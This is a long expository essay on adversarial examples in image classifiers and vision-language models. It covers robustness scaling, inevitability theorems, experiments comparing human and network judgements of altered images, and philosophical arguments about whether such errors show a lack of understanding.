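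According to the fitted line, increasing the number of training images from 1.2 million to 22 billion lowers the failure rate only from 36% to 23%. The quality of the images seems to matter more than their number. The largest version of DINOv2, trained without labels on a carefully selected collection, had the lowest failure rate, 10.3%. Another family of networks, trained on about 155 times as many images, came close to that rate but did not beat it.

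These alterations are not tailored to the network being tested, so a network's success against them is not comparable with robust accuracy. Zimmerli and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 networks on pictures covered with geometric patterns. The networks learned to handle new arrangements of the shapes but not new colours. Earlier attempts to use training to correct errors on fooling images and overturned buses had the same limitation.

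### Whether full robustness is possible

Several theorems imply that, under certain conditions, small changes to an image that alter the classifier's label are unavoidable. Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin explain the idea in *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability* using points on a sphere in n dimensions, where n is the number of pixels. The points belong to one of two categories, depending on whether they lie in the northern or southern hemisphere.

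The squares of a point's n coordinates add up to 1, so the square of its height above the equator averages 1/n. With 150,528 dimensions, a typical height is about 0.0026. Nearly every point is therefore very close to the equator. Moving it by about 0.25% of its length can take it to the other side, so even a classifier that uses the exact rule is vulnerable to small changes.

In this example, however, the correct label changes when the point crosses the equator, so the classifier makes no mistake. An altered photograph of a panda still looks like a panda to people. The argument would excuse a network's errors only if photographs were spread out like points on the sphere, with real pandas very close to real gibbons, and they probably aren't. Salvatore and colleagues found that photographs vary mainly in about 20 dimensions, and people label altered ones without trouble.

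The survey also covers limits on the network itself. A change to the input can grow at every layer. If each of 20 layers could double it, the network could magnify it about a million times. Trainers can prevent this by restricting the weights so that no layer magnifies a change, but for some tasks the restriction must reduce accuracy. These theorems make a general guarantee unlikely, but they don't show that ImageNet classifiers have to stay at 71%.

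### Image-text models and the apple labelled "iPod"

CLIP and similar models learn to match pictures with captions, which gave them a weakness that people can exploit without any calculation. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Gabriel Goh and colleagues described sticking a piece of paper with "iPod" written on it to an apple. CLIP labelled the photograph "iPod".

The team linked this to what they called multimodal neurons, which respond to photographs of a thing, drawings of it and its written name. A spider and the word "spider" have no outline or texture in common, so a neuron that responds to both is responding to something more abstract than the surface cues that ResNet-50 used, which is evidence for a concept. But because the word activates the same neurons as the object, the model can also mistake the word for the object.

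"iPod" is also a more reasonable answer than "ostrich" was for AlexNet's altered photographs, because the word is in the picture and captions often repeat words that a picture contains. CLIP can only choose among the descriptions it receives. If these are "a photo of an apple" and "a photo of an iPod", neither mentions that the apple has a label on it, so a fairer test would add a description that does. Conversational models write their own descriptions, so they can mention both the apple and the label, but they may still give the label too much or too little weight.

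CLIP is also vulnerable to invisible changes. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) describes adversarial training for a small, already trained version of CLIP, using altered pictures from the web and their captions. The retrained model was tested on several image collections with three kinds of attack, which could change each pixel value by at most one step out of 255. It averaged 35.6% accuracy on the attacked images, and 38.4% with extra terms in the training objective.

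Models trained on captions can still be robust. Wang and colleagues' ViT-g also learned from captioned pictures, and its robust accuracy on ImageNet was 71.0% at four times the attack budget. The two tests used different image collections, so the scores aren't directly comparable. But ViT-g is much larger and trained on more than five billion attacked samples, while the small CLIP was only repaired after its original training. These differences probably explain much of the gap.

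### Counting the legs of a three-legged bird

Conversational vision-language models answer questions about a picture in sentences. Some recognise objects in odd poses almost as well as people do. The 2025 attacks on Google Cloud Vision targeted a service that returns labels, so they don't show how easily small perturbations mislead conversational models. But these models do make mistakes on pictures with no hidden perturbations.

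In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), Vo and colleagues edited pictures of familiar things to contradict common knowledge. They gave birds a third leg and mammals a fifth, then asked five models to count the legs, using two versions of the question. Unlike a perturbation, the extra leg is plainly visible and changes the correct answer.

The models gave the right number of legs 2.12% of the time. Of their wrong answers, 94.14% gave the animal's usual number. A model that saw the legs but counted carelessly should have produced a wider range of wrong numbers. Vo and colleagues conclude that the models answered mostly from memorised knowledge without inspecting the legs. The models did badly on six of the test's seven parts, including those with altered logos, flags, chess pieces and patterned grids.

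Failure to detect the legs may still play a part. The models did worse on birds, with 1.01% correct, and the researchers suggest that a bird's thin legs are harder to detect. If the part of the model that processes the image misses the extra leg, the part that writes the answer defaults to the usual number. If the extra leg is detected, the usual number overrides it. The answer is "two" in both cases, so the leg counts alone can't distinguish these faults. A test with invented creatures that have thin legs, but no usual number of them, could help. If a model counted those legs correctly, that would show it can detect thin legs, and its errors on birds would then be due to expectation.

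Older classifiers also relied on expectations, as when one reported sheep on an empty hillside. The newer models can identify the bird but get the number of legs wrong because they rely on the fact that birds have two. A classifier with a fixed list of labels could not make this mistake, since it had no way to express how many legs a bird has. The results date from May 2025, so they don't show whether models released since then would count the third leg.

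## People shown the same images

The definition of an adversarial example depends on how people would label the image, but for years few researchers tested this. They assumed that nobody would see a gibbon in the altered panda or a starfish in an orange pattern on blue. Psychologists and computer scientists have since shown such images to people and compared their answers with the networks'. If people tend to give the same answers as a network, its errors are weaker evidence that it lacks something people have.

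### Guessing the machine's label

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, ran eight experiments with 1,800 people recruited online. In all but one, they told people about a machine that labels pictures and sometimes gives surprising answers, and asked them to guess its answer. They began with 48 of the regular patterns that Nguyen and colleagues had bred to fool AlexNet. Each person saw one pattern at a time with two labels, AlexNet's label for it and a label from another pattern. People chose AlexNet's label 74% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random.

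Colour alone could explain some of this, since an orange-yellow blob looks more like a bagel than a pinwheel. Zhou and Firestone therefore had people choose between AlexNet's first and second labels, such as "bagel" and "pretzel", and 91% of people still did better than chance. When people could choose from all 48 labels, 88% did. When the researchers left out the story about the machine and just asked "What is this?", 90% did, so the result doesn't depend on people imagining how a machine might go wrong.

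The other four experiments used static that networks label as objects, handwritten digits with altered pixels, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and altered 3D objects from the team that made the printed turtle. More than 80% of people did better than chance in each experiment. Zhou and Firestone did not expect anyone to find the gibbon in the panda picture, but they attributed that to the limits of eyes and screens rather than to people's concepts.

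### Two summaries of the same answers

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed these data in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* and calculated how often people agreed with the network on average.

| Images and choice | People above chance | Average agreement | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns, two labels | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Patterns, network's first or second label | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
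| Patterns, 48 labels | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Patterns, 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Static, eight images to choose from | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits, nine labels | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a noisy patch, two labels | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Altered 3D objects, two labels | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

The 88% and the 10.1% come from the same answers. Someone guessing at random among 48 labels for 48 patterns would match the network once on average. Zhou and Firestone counted as above chance everyone who matched it two or more times, and half of those who matched it exactly once. By this rule, a person with two matches counts as much as a person with 48.

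Dujmović and colleagues point out that even blindfolded people would do fairly well on this measure. Someone guessing at random has a 36.4% chance, or (47/48)⁴⁸, of never matching the network, a 37.2% chance of matching it exactly once, and a 26.4% chance of matching it twice or more. Counting everyone with two or more matches and half of those with exactly one gives 45%, so the 88% should be compared with 45%, not with zero. A very high score also requires only a low rate of agreement. If every person had a 10.1% chance of matching the network on each pattern, about 98% of them would count as above chance. In the two experiments with 48 labels, none of the 335 people matched the network on even half of the patterns.

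Each summary supports a different claim. The share of people above chance shows that the patterns gave most people some information about the label, so Nguyen and colleagues went too far when they called some of their images "totally unrecognizable to human eyes". But the average shows that people usually could not name the label. Zhou and Firestone also report that AlexNet's label was among the five most popular human choices for 63% of the patterns, compared with 10.4% by chance, which fits both claims.

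People were probably ruling out labels that didn't fit, which works well against one wrong label but poorly against 47. If they had either recognised a pattern or guessed at random, 74.2% agreement with two labels would mean that they recognised 48% of the patterns and guessed half of the others correctly. With 48 labels, 10.1% agreement would mean that they recognised only 8%. The patterns were the same in both experiments, so recognition and random guessing alone can't explain both results.

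### Wrong options that share the visible features

Dujmović and colleagues tested this explanation by making the wrong labels harder to rule out. For a pattern with a glowing orange curve, which the network labels "volcano", they offered people "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as the alternatives, because these can also have a glowing orange part. Over ten patterns, people chose the network's label 28.5% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. A second group, which saw the same patterns with randomly chosen wrong labels, chose the network's label 49.8% of the time.

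The 28.5% is close to a worst case, since the researchers chose the wrong labels by eye to be tempting. They contrast it with the network's confidence of over 99%, reached with all 1,000 labels available. That contrast is a little unfair, because evolution had kept these patterns for their high scores from the network, with no similar selection for people's answers.

Another of their experiments partly addresses this objection. They took 20 patterns that ten networks labelled confidently and mostly in the same way. When the other labels on offer were tempting, people chose the networks' label slightly less often than they would have by guessing, although any two of the networks agreed more than 90% of the time. People also agreed with one another more than with the networks. The researchers had selected the patterns for agreement between networks, which inflates the 90% figure, but the experiment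 still shows that a cue can lead many networks to the same label without leading people to it.

How well people did also depended on the pattern. Nguyen and colleagues had bred five patterns for each label. Dujmović and colleagues asked one group of people which of the five looked most and least like the labelled object, such as a penguin, then tested other people on the best and worst. People agreed with the network far more often than chance on the best patterns and less often than chance on the worst, although the network was equally confident in both. When the researchers made new static with a gradient attack on AlexNet and ResNet-18, agreement fell to chance, and people did not do significantly better than chance on any single image. The eight static images in the earlier study may have been unusual, since Zhou and Firestone noticed a small object near the centre of many of them.

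The images that the network labels "penguin" therefore include some patterns that remind people of penguins and others that don't. When people and the network respond to the same cue, such as the red stitching of a baseball, the network assigns the label with near certainty based on a cue that people take only as a hint.

Zhou and Firestone partly answer this by pointing out that people distinguish between looking like something and appearing to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone thinking it is one. A classifier that has to pick a label can't make this distinction, so its "baseball" might mean only that the pattern looks more like a baseball than like anything else on the list. This would explain the choice of label, but not the high confidence.

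### Altered photographs, seen for a fraction of a second

The patterns in these experiments look strange to everyone. The better-known perturbations are harder to test on people, who see the original object so clearly that a faint signal towards another label is unlikely to change their answer. Elsayed and colleagues, in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, dealt with this by giving people very little time to look at each image.

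The researchers designed perturbations to fool ten networks at once. They gave each network an extra layer that blurs the image away from its centre, as the eye does. Each pixel value could change by up to 32 steps on a 255-step scale, enough for people to notice but not enough to hide the object. Each of the 38 participants saw a photograph for about 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of black-and-white patterns, and then chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog".

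As a control, the researchers turned the perturbation upside down before adding it to the photograph. This kept its strength and general appearance, but it no longer lined up with the picture. They tested both versions on two networks that they had not used to build the attack. The upside-down perturbations changed the networks' answers in fewer than 1.5% of cases, while the upright ones fooled them in 57% to 89%, depending on the images.

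People made more errors with the upright perturbations than with the flipped ones. A later paper, *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), puts the effect at between 4 and 9 percentage points, apparently based on the same 38 people. In the sessions with cats and dogs, only 22 of 35 people did worse with the upright perturbations.

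An upright perturbation might cover the parts of a cat that distinguish it from a dog. Veerabadran and colleagues found a sign of this when they gave 50 other people unlimited time with images of cats and dogs. The error rate was 13.5% with the upright perturbation and 8.9% with the flipped one, so hidden details may also cause some of the effect under time pressure.

Elsayed and colleagues had included a test that avoids this problem. They showed people, for example, an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and allowed only the answers "cat" and "dog". The photograph contained neither animal, so a perturbation that only hid details would have left people choosing each label half the time. For all three pairs of labels, people chose the label the attack aimed at significantly more often. The bias was clear in quick answers but not significant in slow ones.

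The researchers suggest two explanations for why people are fooled less when they have more time to look. The brain has many connections that run backwards from later stages of vision to earlier ones, and these may correct a first impression. Or people may remain vulnerable however long they look, but in a way that an attack built on networks without such connections can't exploit. Ollikka and colleagues saw a similar effect of viewing time with rotated objects.

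### Small perturbations and unlimited time

Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit and used budgets of 2 to 16 steps, which are typical of attacks on networks. They put two versions of the same photograph side by side and asked which looked more like, say, a cat. Since both versions showed the same object, recognising it was no help with the question. Nearly 400 people took part in each of three experiments:

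- In one, the photograph really showed the named object, and the attack had made one version more "cat" and the other less "cat" for the networks. People might have picked whichever version looked sharper.
- In another, the photograph showed something else. One version had a perturbation towards "cat" and the other had the same perturbation in mirror image. People might have picked the version that looked more distorted, though a separate test suggested they did not.
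- In the third, one version of an unrelated photograph had a perturbation towards "cat" and the other had one towards "truck". The researchers asked sometimes for the more cat-like version and sometimes for the more truck-like one. A general preference for sharp or distorted pictures can't explain answers that change with the question.

People leaned towards the networks' answer in all three experiments. Averaged over the four budgets, the bias was about 3 to 5 percentage points above 50% in the experiment with real examples of the object and 5 to 7 points above in the other two. It grew with the budget but was already detectable at two steps.

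At that budget, people in the cat-and-truck experiment chose the version the attack favoured 52% of the time. A network not used to make the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time. If people and the network had each detected the signal on some trials and guessed on the rest, these rates would mean that people detected it on 4% of trials and the network on about 71%.

A 52% result could come from very weak impressions, without anyone seeing a cat, because people only had to say which of two pictures of, for instance, an omelette was more cat-like. When people labelled single altered images, they made relatively few errors even at 16 steps. The same perturbations usually change a network's label, so "people are fooled too" is too strong a summary of these experiments.

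Still, meaningless noise would not bias people towards a particular label, so the bias needs an explanation. Perturbations from convolutional networks and from transformers both influenced people, so the cause is probably not a resemblance between the brain and one network design. Veerabadran and colleagues think that people and networks are sensitive to some of the same subtle regularities in natural images. This fits with what Ilyas and colleagues found, that perturbations can contain patterns that really predict the new label. People may pick up some of these patterns but give them far less weight than the object's shape.

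The result may not extend to perturbations made against a single network, like the one that got the panda labelled a "gibbon". Elsayed and colleagues illustrate this with an image of a cat that they altered so that networks would classify it as a dog. The fewer networks they attacked, the less the image looked like a dog. In a direct comparison, Veerabadran and colleagues found that people preferred the perturbations made with transformers to those made with convolutional networks. The transformers' perturbations followed the edges in the photograph more closely, and people may have been responding to those changes in outline.

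People also cope well with alterations that are easy to see. Zimmerli and colleagues laid geometric masks over photographs from ten easily distinguished categories, in a configuration that had fooled some networks especially often. Six people with no time limit labelled over 93% of the images correctly at every level of difficulty. The group was small, but the result confirms that the masks left the objects recognisable.

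### Perturbations that change what people see

Attacks on ordinary networks bias people slightly at most, but Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) found in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* that attacks on networks with adversarial training can bias them much more. They showed people each picture for 200 milliseconds and asked them to choose among nine categories, such as dog, bird and crab. All the perturbations came from versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in their adversarial training.

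The largest changes in the main comparison moved an image a straight-line distance of 30. Spread evenly over the image's 150,528 values, a change of that size shifts each value by about 20 of the 255 steps. Two typical ImageNet photographs are about 130 apart, and random noise of length 30 hardly affects what people recognise.

| Perturbation of length 30 | Effect on people |
|---|---|
| From an ordinary network | Almost none |
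| From a robust network, away from the original category | About 90% no longer report the original category |
| From a robust network, towards a chosen category | 60% report the chosen category (11% by chance) |

Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, so the result didn't depend on the short exposure. The starting photograph didn't have to resemble the target either. With arbitrary pictures from the internet and social media, people still reported the chosen category 55% of the time. Mixing in part of a real photograph of the target, within the same limit on distance, had practically no effect, so the robust network's changes were a much more efficient way to make a dog look like a bird.

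People who call the altered dog a bird may not be mistaken. If people decide the correct label, and most viewers now see a bird, the picture has arguably become a picture of a bird. Bartoldson and colleagues found the same problem with some of the attacked images in a standard test.

Networks are far more sensitive to directed changes than to random noise of the same size, and the experiment found the same asymmetry in people. This weakens a contrast that critics often draw between the two. An ordinary network still differs from people in that the directed changes that affect it have almost no effect on them. Robust networks respond to more of the changes that affect people, though people needed a change about twice as large as a comparable robust network did before their answers shifted equally often.

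*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) reports similar evidence from the opposite kind of image, one altered strongly in a way meant to keep a network's response the same. People sorting these images into 12 categories recognised them more easily when they were made using a robust network. For images from every robust network tested, but only some of the ordinary ones, other networks' performance was closely related to people's.

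### Pictures on which two models disagree

An attacker can find directions that affect both people and a network even if the two disagree about many other pictures. In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) proposed testing for disagreement directly by searching for an image that one model confidently labels a 7 and another confidently labels a 3. In its simplest form, the score they maximised is the smaller of the probabilities the two models give those labels, so an image scores well only if both models are confident. A person shown the image can agree with at most one of them.

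Researchers compared a total of 90 people with nine models that classify handwritten digits and seven that classify small photographs. People rated how likely each of the ten possible labels was to apply, rather than picking one, and could rate all of them at zero. The models could do the same, because the researchers had replaced softmax with a separate yes-or-no output for each label.

Digit networks that were free to reject every label still confidently found digits in images that people could not recognise as digits. Pairs of ordinary networks found different digits in the same image, and a network that had seen many pictures without digits in training made the same kind of error. The defence that a classifier has to choose something therefore does not explain these errors.

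Models that had learned how probable an image is, as well as how to label it, came closest to people's ratings overall, but no model predicted a person's ratings as well as other people's ratings did. Among the digit models, some ordinary classifiers predicted people's answers to normal test images better than the best overall model did, so a model can resemble people closely on familiar pictures but still do so poorly on strange ones.

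### Robust networks against sixty people

Reznik and colleagues brought this test to ImageNet, using four networks with adversarial training. To avoid pictures that people would find meaningless, they did not adjust pixels directly. They searched among the pictures that an image generator called BigGAN can produce. For two networks with different target labels a and b, the search minimised

−log p₁(a | x) − log p₂(b | x)

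where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities the two networks give for image x. If both give their target label 90%, the total is 0.21. If one gives 99% and the other 1%, it is 4.6, so the search favours pictures on which both networks are confident.

Four networks form six pairs, and the two networks in a pair can be given different labels in 56 ways from a set of eight, which included "lion", "race car" and "container ship". With three pictures for each combination, this gave 1,008 images. Sixty people each judged 168 of them, without a time limit, so that ten people judged each image. They chose between the two networks' labels and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. They did not know that the labels came from networks.

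| Compared with one person's choice | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Each of the four networks, on images made with it | 48.6% to 51.3% |
| The same four, on images made with the other three | 64.6% to 72.0% |
| 17 other robust networks, average | 67.3% |
| Another person, average | 81.3% |
| Majority of the other nine people, on images made with each network | 85.0% to 86.8% |

The result in the top row, which looks the most damaging, partly follows from the design. Suppose one network labels an image "lion" and the other labels it "race car". A person who has to choose between these labels agrees with exactly one network, so the pair's average agreement is 50% whatever the person answers. Every network appears in three of the six pairs, so the average for all four is also fixed at about 50%. The published figures for the four networks, 51.3%, 50.8%, 49.3% and 48.6%, average exactly 50%.

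The same constraint weakens two further checks. Average agreement stayed near 50% for images on which all ten people gave the same answer, and for answers that people called certain. Each of those answers also matches one network and contradicts the other, so the average could hardly have been far from 50%.

An individual network could still have scored well. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one of the four networks, that network agreed with them 85.5% to 87.9% of the time. The other three would have had to average about 38% to keep the overall average at 50%. In the real data, no network stood out in this way, so the top row shows that none of the four is much closer to people than the others. It also shows that each network confidently gives many of these images a label that most people reject. It can't show how far all four are from people, because four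 excellent networks would also average 50% on images chosen to make them disagree.

The 17 other networks are better evidence because nobody had used them to make or select the images, so nothing forced their average towards 50%. On average, they agreed with a person 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed 81.3% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the networks beat chance by 17.3 points, a little more than half of the people's 31.3. Individual networks ranged from 60.7% to 73.2%, so even the best agreed with people less often than people agreed with each other.

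The comparison still favours people somewhat. Two robust networks disagree on every image, and similarly trained networks may also classify these images inconsistently. The 17 networks agreed with one another only 67.2% of the time, about as often as they agreed with people. If the images had instead been selected because two particular people disagreed on them, agreement between other people might also have fallen. Reznik and colleagues mention a suggestion that individual people may have adversarial weaknesses of their own, which are hard to find because nobody can run an attack on one person's brain. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) comes closer to such a test by using images from the borders between a network's categories to study how people's perceptions differ.

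These results are compatible with the experiments of Gaziv and colleagues. Adversarial training controls a network's answers only for images very close to its training photographs. It can teach the network which small changes matter to people without teaching it whether people would see a lion or a race car in a picture far from any photograph. Among the 17 networks, those with higher robust accuracy did not agree significantly more with people.

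This supports the complaint that a network's concepts have the wrong boundaries more directly than a fooling image does, because most people agreed on an answer. But all 21 networks had learned to resist the same kind of attack, with a budget of four steps. Reznik and colleagues also did not test the text-to-image models that Jaini and colleagues had turned into classifiers. Those models are much closer to people in their use of shape, and the boundaries of their concepts might be more human too.

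## Do the errors show a lack of understanding?

People share some of the networks' weaknesses, but hardly anyone would mistake the altered rifles for a helicopter. That difference is the basis of a short argument:

1. Anyone who understands what a rifle is would not call it a helicopter while the rifle is plainly visible.
2. Google's classifier labelled plainly visible rifles a helicopter.
3. So the classifier does not understand what a rifle is.

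If both premises are true, so is the conclusion. The second is probably true, as long as giving a label counts as calling something by a name. The first could mean that people who understand rifles never make this mistake, which is false, since anyone can say the wrong word by accident. It could also mean that they normally get it right, but then the classifier meets the same standard, because it labelled the original photograph correctly and the attackers had to search for a version that it got wrong.

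A critic can fix the premise by saying that someone who understands what a rifle is would not change their answer because of something irrelevant to whether the object is a rifle. Fine grain in a picture seems irrelevant to that.

### What the critics have claimed

The best-known critics make narrower claims than this. Goodfellow and colleagues came close when they wrote that classifiers had not learned the true underlying concepts. Chaz Firestone, the psychologist who worked with Zhou on the guessing experiments, collects other verdicts in a later article, *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020). He quotes one team who saw "an astonishing difference in the information processing of humans and machines". He also cites *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, among works that take strange failures to suggest that a network's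 humanlike successes have unhumanlike origins.

Those claims are about whether networks work like people. A system could understand rifles without working like a person, and Firestone notes that the two questions are separate.

Jeffrey Bowers and Gaurav Malhotra, who had taken part in Dujmović's reanalysis of the guessing experiments, conclude with colleagues in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (2023) that current networks are not good models of human object recognition, let alone the best ones. Supporters of the networks often point to Brain-Score, a set of tests that rates how well a network predicts people's and monkeys' answers and the activity in monkeys' brains. The pictures in such tests differ in shape, colour, texture and size at once, and the score averages over all these differences. If the faces in a test share both a shape and a colour, for example,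 a network that sorts by colour can predict the responses of a brain that sorts by shape. Bowers and colleagues want experiments that change one thing at a time, and they write that in such experiments networks account for almost no findings from psychology.

*Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026), a blog post about their work, states the underlying principle that data support a claim only if the method could have shown the claim to be false. The argument from the rifles is also hard to defend by this standard. The attackers searched until the label changed, and nobody can run an equally thorough search on a human brain to find out whether it would also fool someone who understands rifles.

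Many commentators took the 2023 article as a call to abandon neural networks. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues deny this in their reply, *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*. They point out that the first approach they had recommended was to keep working with networks but change their design and training. They also quote Geoffrey Hinton, one of AlexNet's creators, who thinks that networks must learn to represent how parts make up a whole to understand images "in the same way as people do". For a rifle, that would mean representing how the barrel, stock and trigger fit together.

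Researchers disagree about whether the gap is closing. Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos (2023) replied to Bowers that later models often overcome the limitations of current ones. Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, report that networks have moved further from human strategies as they have become larger and more accurate. The rise in shape bias since 2018 is some evidence that the gap is closing, although shape bias measures only one part of a network's strategy.

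### What a system knows and what it does

Firestone's reply to the critics relies on the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when asked to use that knowledge. An English speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim".

Psychologists use the distinction when they study infants. Babies drop their toys as if they had no idea that things fall, but they may just have poor control of their hands. When researchers showed them puppet shows, the babies looked longer at objects that floated without support, as if surprised, which suggests they knew more about falling than their handling of toys had shown.

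Firestone argues that tests of networks can also fail to reveal knowledge. One possible cause is that the person and the network receive different input. Some perturbations are too small to change the brightness of an ordinary screen by even one step, so a person sees the original picture while the network receives the perturbed file. Their answers may therefore differ because of the limits of the screen and the eye, rather than a difference in understanding.

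This reply is good for changes that small but poor for the rifles, because people who notice the grain still see rifles. Firestone also writes that people classify an altered cat as a dog when they see it briefly, but this describes one striking picture from the experiment by Elsayed and colleagues. Across the whole experiment, such alterations raised people's error rate only modestly.

Another possible cause is the fixed list of labels. An ImageNet network has no label for a pattern that looks like a crossword puzzle but isn't one. Its top label can also leave out other things it has detected. If one person labels Michelangelo's *David* "man" and another labels it "marble", they probably see the same statue. Likewise, a network that chooses "golf ball" for a teapot with a golf ball's surface may have ranked "teapot" second.

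A forced choice between labels can't explain these errors. The scores show that ResNet-50 assigned almost no probability to any kind of cat when given the cat with elephant skin. Google's service, which mislabeled the rifles, could return several labels at once. Networks that could reject every digit also classified meaningless patterns as digits.

The task can also favour people. In an experiment that Firestone describes, people recognised objects from small patches of images until the patches shrank below a certain size, when their accuracy fell sharply. Networks' accuracy fell gradually, and the researchers took this as evidence that people and networks recognise objects differently. But they had chosen the patches to suit people. When another team used patches selected by the networks, the networks' accuracy fell sharply too.

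An ingenious defender could excuse any failure in this way, and "competence" would then mean very little. To guard against this, Firestone suggests removing the suspected obstacle and testing again. For example, a chimpanzee's throat may be unable to produce English words, so psychologists taught a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky sign language instead. He never learned its grammar, which made it more likely that he lacked the capacity for language itself.

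Firestone's example of a real gap in networks' abilities is judging whether two simple shapes are the same. Nine convolutional networks did no better than chance, or barely better. On one problem that people learn from six examples, the best network was not significantly above chance after a million examples. Even ducklings can learn similar tasks. People's sharper eyesight doesn't explain the difference, and neither do the answer choices, since people and networks had the same two.

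Later work narrowed this conclusion. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, found that visual reasoning tasks may not require the feedback connections that earlier researchers thought necessary. Firestone had already mentioned one of their solutions, but called it an inefficient use of brute force. So the same-or-different result is stronger evidence of how little those networks learned from a million examples than of a limit on what any such network could learn.

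### Errors that people cannot help making

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions. Someone who has just measured the lines still sees one as longer. The arrowheads are irrelevant to length, but nobody would conclude from their effect that this person doesn't understand length. So the critic's repaired premise fails for people too, at least for how things look to them.

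Bowers and colleagues explain why a good visual system can still make such errors. The image on the retina depends on an object's distance, its angle and the light, so the visual system has to estimate the object's real size and colour. The mechanisms that make these estimates also produce illusions of size, colour and motion. Bowers and colleagues count this against networks, because a good model of human vision should have the same illusions for the same reasons. In 2020, Firestone described the evidence as mixed, with networks showing some human illusions but not others. A network without our illusions probably doesn't see as we do, but the fact that we have them shows that a system can make errors and still understand what it sees.

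An illusion isn't taken to show a lack of understanding, because the mechanism that produces it is usually right. Anyone who defends classifiers on the same grounds has to show that their mistakes also come from a mechanism that is usually right. Networks that learned correct labels from mislabelled images support this defence for some perturbations, but Nakkiran's artificial examples contained nothing useful for classification.

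A more serious difference is that people can correct the mistake an illusion causes. Once they measure the lines, they say the lines are equal, even though they still look unequal. An ordinary classifier has no second source of information and no way to correct its first answer.

Comparing classifiers with people can still unfairly favour the critic. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner warns against "anthropofabulation", his word for judging animals and machines against an inflated idea of human ability. Readers of the premise about rifles may imagine an alert person with plenty of time, but people who saw rotated objects for only a fraction of a second did much worse than such a person would.

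### Signal, noise or artefact

Buckner has also questioned whether the grain in an altered photograph is as irrelevant as it looks. After the relabelling experiment, critics tended to call the patterns in adversarial perturbations noise, while defenders called them real features of the world. Buckner (2020), in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*, argues that some may be artefacts. An artefact is a regular, repeatable pattern that arises when an instrument processes a signal. For example, the flare that a bright lamp leaves in a photograph appears in the same way every time, so it isn't noise, but it wasn't present in the scene itself.

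Artefacts can carry information. A train's horn sounds higher when the train is approaching than when it is moving away, which is called the Doppler effect. A listener who doesn't know about the effect may think that the horn itself changes pitch. Someone who does know can work out the speed of a source from the shift, as weather forecasters do.

Buckner's other main example, the Gibbs phenomenon, is closer to what a network does. Engineers often approximate a signal by adding smooth waves together. A signal that switches abruptly between −1 and 1 can be written as

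(4/π) · [sin x + (sin 3x)/3 + (sin 5x)/5 + …]

The sum overshoots just after each jump, and adding more waves moves the overshoot closer to the jump but never removes it. With five waves, the sum peaks at about 1.182, 5% of a full cycle after the jump. With 125 waves, it still peaks at about 1.179, but only 0.2% of a cycle after the jump.

The overshoot shows fairly precisely where the signal jumps, but gives a false value for the signal at that point. Whether to keep it depends on the purpose. Buckner imagines a doctor who processes a heart recording in this way. The overshoot may help her time the heartbeats, but it could cause a serious mistake if she needs the voltage to set a pacemaker.

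Something similar could happen inside a classifier. Suppose that photographs of gibbons regularly cause a pattern in a network's late layers, and that the pattern depends as much on the network's arithmetic as on the animals. The pattern would predict "gibbon" on ordinary photographs, but an attacker could produce it without a gibbon. Like the listener by the railway, the network would then be responding to something real but misinterpreting it.

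The relabelling experiment is evidence against the artefact theory for at least some perturbations. If a pattern came only from one network's processing, it should not help a network of a different design, but in the experiment it did. A defender of the theory can answer that the designs have many steps in common and may share artefacts, as cameras with similar lenses produce similar flares. Researchers have traced one artefact, the faint checkerboards in pictures from early image generators, to the way the networks enlarged small images. A different method of enlarging them reduced the pattern.

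### Emeralds and unfamiliar patterns

If a pattern predicts a label but people can't see it, should anyone rely on it? Buckner connects this question to the philosopher Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction".

All emeralds examined so far are green, so we expect the next ones to be green. Goodman invented the word "grue", which applies to things that are green before some future time t or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is also grue, so the same evidence seems to support the prediction that emeralds will look blue after t, which nobody believes. Mentioning a time doesn't disqualify "grue", because "green" can also be defined in terms of a time. If "bleen" applies to things that are blue before t or green after it, "green" can be defined as "grue before t and bleen afterwards". Goodman concluded that people prefer "green" only because it is entrenched in their habits of classification.

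W. V. Quine thought the habit had a better basis, because evolution shaped human senses to notice features that helped our ancestors survive. The features that strike us as natural therefore have a record of success. Buckner points out that adversarial patterns are by definition not natural in this sense, since they change the network's answer and not ours. But this does not make them bad predictors. Quine himself expected mature sciences to gradually drop our inborn sense of similarity and keep whatever features predict best.

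Many birds, for example, have four types of colour receptor where most people have three, so plumage that looks dull to us may look vivid to a potential mate. The extra colours are real even though most people can't see them. Buckner also speculates that AlphaFold, a program that predicts how proteins fold, owes its success to patterns spread across the whole molecule that people could not grasp. If so, biologists would gain accurate predictions but perhaps lose the feeling of understanding they expect from an explanation.

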